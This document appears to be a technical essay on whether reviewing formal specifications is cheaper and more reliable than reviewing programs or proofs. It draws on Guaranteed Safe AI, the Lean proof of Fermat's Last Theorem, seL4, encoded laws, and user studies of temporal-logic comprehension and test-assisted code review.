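| Expert scenarios | Wrong results in the cases the expert chose | Errors in other cases; a misreading the expert shares |
| Differential testing | Every input on which two encodings differ, if a solver can search them all | A misreading both encoders share |
| Metamorphic tests | Results that break a known pattern, such as a benefit that rises with income | Errors that fit the pattern, such as a misplaced ceiling |
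| Vacuity checks | Requirements that never apply | Requirements that apply but are wrong; missing requirements |
| Mutation | Requirements too weak to detect a small change | An error that the program and the specification share |
| Translation back into prose | Differences that a reader can see in the two texts | Differences that the new prose smooths over |
| Automatic judges | Many missing or altered conditions | Errors that depend on context the judge lacks; often, the second error in a statement |

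## Whether reviewing the formal statement is cheaper than reviewing the argument

If a machine checks the argument and a person reads only the formal statement, the person saves more time the longer the argument is. A proof ten times as long takes about ten times as long to follow, but the statement stays the same.

### A proposal for AI systems with guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply this idea to AI safety. They want developers of powerful AI systems to supply three things besides the system itself. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can remain as hard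 to understand as neural networks are now. A proof may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check, so people need to understand only the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

A person can understand the verifier without knowing what it has verified. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that people must be able to trust the world model, and that specifications become harder to write as AI systems take on more open-ended work. One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, which would require a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. Other examples are much easier to specify. When an AI system translates a program from C into Rust, the main requirement is that the old and new programs behave alike. That requirement is short because the old program supplies the details, and its users already accept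 what it does.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to the whole scheme, saying that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a self-driving car never hits a pedestrian, in a world model where pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second. The safety statement fits on one line, but the proof doesn't cover a child who runs faster than that, and a reviewer can discover this only by reading the world model.

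Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They would also include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

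This is a good defence of world models, since an assumption is easier to criticize once it is written down, but it doesn't reduce how much reviewers have to read. Some critics also doubt that anyone could write the specifications. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Hatfield-Dodds and others, one commenter calls it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties.

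### What a review costs

The cost of a review is the reader's time plus the expected cost of the errors that the reader misses:

cost = hours × hourly rate + P(error) × P(reader misses it) × loss

The time counted for reviewing a formal statement must include reading every definition it depends on, as well as any world model, while the time for reviewing a program or proof includes following each step.

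Take a 50-line specification and the 500-line program that is supposed to meet it. All the figures here are invented:

| | Read the specification | Read the program |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time, at 100 an hour | 2 hours, 200 | 20 hours, 2,000 |
| Chance of a serious error | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the reader misses it | 35% | 20% |
| Total cost if an error costs 10,000 | 550 | 2,200 |
| Total cost if an error costs 1,000,000 | 35,200 | 22,000 |

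Reading the specification is cheaper if an error costs less than 120,000. Above that, the extra missed errors cost more than the 18 hours saved are worth. The result depends heavily on the two miss rates. If readers miss more errors in programs than in specifications, which is quite possible with long programs, reading the specification is cheaper whatever an error costs.

The chance of an error will usually differ too, because the two readers are looking for different things. A verified program has no bugs that the specification rules out, so the reader of the specification mainly has to find mistranslated or missing requirements. The reader of an unverified program has to find misreadings of the requirements and ordinary bugs. With a proof written in English, the reader has no translation to check, whereas at least 14% of a sample of reviewed Lean statements were unfaithful to their sources.

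### Four lines of statement, 13 million lines of proof

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best case for reading only the statement. The final theorem takes four lines of Lean, whereas reading all 13 million lines of code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days.

Compiling the code can also take more memory than a reviewer has. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes Xena to look at the code, but the mathematician's computer ran out of memory while compiling it. The code did compile on a machine that Anthropic then lent, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers of the four lines cannot compile the code themselves and have to trust someone who has.

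Comparing the formal statement with the 13 million lines also overstates how much reading it saves, because nobody would have reviewed the theorem by reading those lines. Realistically, a reviewer would read the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, a 109-page paper with a 20-page companion written with Richard Taylor. Both papers rely on many earlier results. Reviewing that argument was slow but worthwhile, because a reviewer's questions about the proof Wiles announced in 1993 exposed a gap that took about a year to repair.

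The four lines are enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Number theorists may want to reuse the intermediate results, which are harder to review. The proof supposes that Fermat's equation has a solution and uses it to build an elliptic curve, called a Frey curve. It then shows that this curve is *modular*, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form, and derives a contradiction.

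In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared selected intermediate results with the mathematical literature. For each result, an AI agent listed the differences between the paper and the code, and a second agent challenged the list. The code follows the classical strategy, but some of its results cover only Frey curves, and others use different definitions. For example, one standard account gives several equivalent conditions for an elliptic curve to be modular, including the existence of a certain kind of map to it from a standard curve. The Lean definition instead requires the coefficients of a modular form to match numbers obtained by counting the curve's points modulo primes. Deriving the map from the Lean definition requires a further theorem, which the audit did not find in the code.

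Asher found no difference that amounted to a mathematical error. The audit may have missed something, since AI agents did both passes and the code is enormous. But it shows that how much someone has to read depends on which result they want to use. Anyone using the modularity result for another purpose has to study definitions that don't matter for Fermat's theorem.

### When the definitions are long

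Fermat's theorem has a short statement because it uses only natural numbers, powers and inequalities, whose definitions many people have already checked and used. Other statements need thousands of lines of new definitions:

| Formal statement | What a person has to read | Other code |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 4 lines | 13 million lines of proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | More than 250,000 lines imported by the file with the statement |
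| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines of definitions | None; this is only a statement |
| seL4 kernel | About 4,900 lines of specification | 8,700 lines of C; about 200,000 lines of proof |

At one minute per line, which is only a guess for such dense material, reading the definitions would take 93 hours for the classification of finite simple groups and 167 hours for the Hodge conjecture. For the classification, that is still far less time than reading the original proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages of journal articles. But 93 hours is long enough to explain why Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

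Some of this review has to be done only once. The statement of the Hodge conjecture is long because Mathlib does not yet include some of the necessary concepts. Once it does, reviewers will have much less new material to read for the next theorem that uses them. Long definitions are therefore a bigger obstacle for a single result in a new area than for a later result in an established one.

The benefit is different for seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009. A kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Nobody would read 200,000 lines of proof to find out what the kernel does, so the realistic alternative to reading the specification is reading the C code. The specification is more than half as long as the code, so the saving in lines is modest. The main gain is that a reader no longer has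 to look for places where the code departs from the specification, because the proof has ruled those out. In the cost formula, verifying seL4 reduces the chance of an error much more than it reduces the hours.

### Laws whose specification is the program

For an executable law, reviewers usually don't get even the modest reduction in lines to read, because the specification is also the program. The Python function for the invented benefit, for example, both defines the rule and calculates payments. Someone could write a second formal version and prove that the two agree, but it would be about as long as the first and just as hard to compare with the English. Someone who wants to know whether France's 92,000-line tax program follows the tax code has no short theorem to read instead.

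A short statement can still cover part of a law. A verifier could prove that nobody with an income above 20,000 receives the benefit, and a reader could check that sentence in seconds. But it doesn't specify what everyone else should receive. A set of statements that determined every payment would be about as long as the program.

*When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018) considers a more radical solution for laws that computers enforce, such as the EU's limits on lorry drivers' hours. It objects that when such a law is unclear, programmers rather than legislators decide what is legally correct, and suggests that the algorithm or its implementation could be the official law. The program would then have no separate text to diverge from, but legislators would have to review the code themselves, because they would need to understand it before voting on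 it. Official code can also do things people don't want, as happened to investors in The DAO.

Jespersen and colleagues' stronger argument for writing laws formally is that software can then check general properties, such as whether the rules contradict each other. In one of their examples, a driver who takes a shortened weekly rest must make up the missing hours before the end of the third week afterwards. The rule sets no earliest date, so read literally, it accepts extra rest that the driver took three years earlier. A careful reader could easily miss this because every word in the rule is sensible. Checking that the extra rest never comes before the shortened one would expose the problem, but as with Balancer's pools, somebody would have to think of that property first.

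### Readers who checked a robot's rules

How often readers miss errors is the least certain part of the cost formula. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how a robot or other system should behave over time. In this logic, G[0,20] means "at every step from 0 to 20" and F[0,20] means "at some step from 0 to 20".

Each of the 62 participants saw 30 short specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or whether some plans that satisfied it could lose. An invented specification in the same style is:

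F[0,20](at_flag) ∧ F[0,20](at_home)

A robot that starts at home and walks to the flag satisfies both halves of this statement without bringing the flag back, even though the statement seems to describe fetching it.

Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have got about 50%. Participants tended to recognize valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Approving a faulty specification is the more serious mistake, because a reviewer's job is to catch them. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

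Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, and familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). These participants were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. The study does not report how long participants took.

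Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic specifications are easy for people to interpret, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### More time but no clear gain in accuracy

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up study with 55 people, designed to make readers think harder. Participants judged ten specifications for a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. One group only read the specifications. The other two also had to draw routes that satisfied each specification before answering. They needed three winning routes to call a specification valid and one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

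| Group | Correct answers | Average time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes that software checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and guessing would give 50% because participants chose between two answers. The first study offered three answers, so this result doesn't show that participants did better than those in the first study. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled reading time without clearly reducing errors, although with about 15 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points.

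The routes help to explain the errors. When the software did not check them, 34% of the routes broke the specification, which means many participants had misunderstood what it allowed. But when a specification was invalid, people who drew permitted routes were more likely to answer wrongly. They had probably found three winning routes and concluded that every permitted route would win. One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and look for ways the rules would let it.

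Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of experience with formal methods, but their sample included many complete novices, and the task was a grid game, which is a poor substitute for a reviewer's own field. They suggest that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants might do better than experts in logic because they are used to finding ways around rules. If so, lawyers may review encoded laws well even if they find the notation difficult, but this study did not test them.

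### One-line formulas

People also misread much shorter statements. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is an older, simpler logic for describing sequences of events, without numerical time limits. Two researchers became interested in how people understand LTL after attending a talk that introduced it with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) then asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

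| Participants | Errors from formula to English | Errors from English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

All three groups made about half as many errors when reading as when writing. This supports the idea that people can review a specification more reliably than they can write one. But even the researchers, who had all used or studied LTL before, misread about one formula in seven. Someone with an independent 15% chance of misreading each formula would have a 96% chance of misreading at least one in a 20-formula specification, though not every misreading would hide an error.

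The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose the invented benefit must stop whenever a resident receives a student grant. A writer might encode this as

grant → not paid

In LTL, a formula without a time operator concerns only the first moment, so this one prevents payment only if the resident has a grant in the first month. The correct version is "always (grant → not paid)". When translating formulas into English, participants tended to make the opposite mistake and add an "always" that wasn't there. A writer and a reviewer with the same misunderstanding would agree on the faulty formula, because the reviewer would read it as if it included the "always" that the writer forgot.

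Many participants also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "paid until reviewed" requires a review to happen eventually. About half of the 2021 students thought it also allowed payments to continue forever without a review, and a lawyer might well read the English sentence that way.

The 2021 students took a median of 93 minutes to answer 19 questions, or about five minutes each, including breaks when they left the page open. Some questions required writing a formula, so the figure doesn't measure reading speed.

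### Experience with the Z notation

Earlier studies used Z, a notation based on set theory for specifying software. According to Siu and colleagues, Rick Vinter and co-workers found in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z often relied on the habits of everyday language instead of logic. For example, they treated a rule as relevant to a case because both contained the same words. The problem was worse when specifications described familiar real-world things, which is a bad sign for legal rules about families, income and work.

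Years of experience with formal methods were the best predictor of accuracy in Vinter's studies. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. A 2014 study by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer had more encouraging results for students taking a specification course. They were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations that the specification left incomplete. Noticing what a specification leaves out is evidently harder than knowing what its symbols mean, and it is what a reviewer most needs to do.

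### Reviewing code with the help of tests

Readers may do better with examples than with general statements. TiCoder, a system for reviewing AI-written code, shows the user a possible input and result and asks whether the result is right. It then discards any version of the code that conflicts with the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest having AI systems find cases where two candidate safety specifications differ.

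In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Lahiri later described them as professional developers, but most were academics. In each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct function among five AI suggestions. They did one task with the code alone, one after judging two tests, and one after supplying the results of two tests.

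| Method of review | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Judge whether each test is right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supply the result of each test | 64% | 254 seconds |

Participants gave significantly more correct answers when they judged tests than when they only read the code. The improvement from supplying results was not significant, nor were the differences in time. Participants also reported less mental effort with both kinds of test.

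Part of the improvement came from having less code to read. After participants judged the tests correctly, only three or four suggestions remained. A random pick from three suggestions would be right 33% of the time, compared with 20% for five, so the shorter list alone does not explain the increase from 40% to 84%.

One task shows a weakness of asking people to approve results. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. When TiCoder proposed 0, every participant approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that some participants might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. After a wrong approval, TiCoder discards the correct program.

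Experts who write scenarios for a legal program can check its results more quickly if they are shown each result and asked whether it looks right, but they are more likely to notice a mistake if they work out the result themselves first.

None of these experiments directly compares the two kinds of review. In the studies of temporal logic, nobody reviewed the corresponding program or proof. In the TiCoder study, everyone read code, with or without tests. To compare them directly, researchers could give one group a specification and another group the program, with the same misreading planted in each document, and record how long each group took and which errors it missed. For mathematics, the second group would read the written proof. Without such an experiment, the miss rates in the cost formula remain guesses, even for Fermat's theorem, where the statement is far shorter than the proof.

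### How long it takes to encode a law

Encoding a law takes considerable effort before anyone reviews the result. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports that a proficient coder can encode four to five pages of legal text a day and that burnout is very common. Both claims are anecdotal and come without data. The pace is plausible, since participants in the Italian experiment by Cristani and colleagues needed about two hours per page, or four pages in an eight-hour day. But pages of law vary a lot in length and difficulty, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

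At four to five pages a day, one coder would need 20 to 25 working days just to write the code for a 100-page act. If a reviewer could compare the code with the act five times as fast as the coder wrote it, the review would add four or five days. Differential testing would require a second encoding, adding another 20 to 25 days plus the time needed to compare the two. For a small act that affects few people, the review may be all that is worth paying for. For a benefit paid to millions, a misread threshold would cost far more than an extra month of one coder's time.
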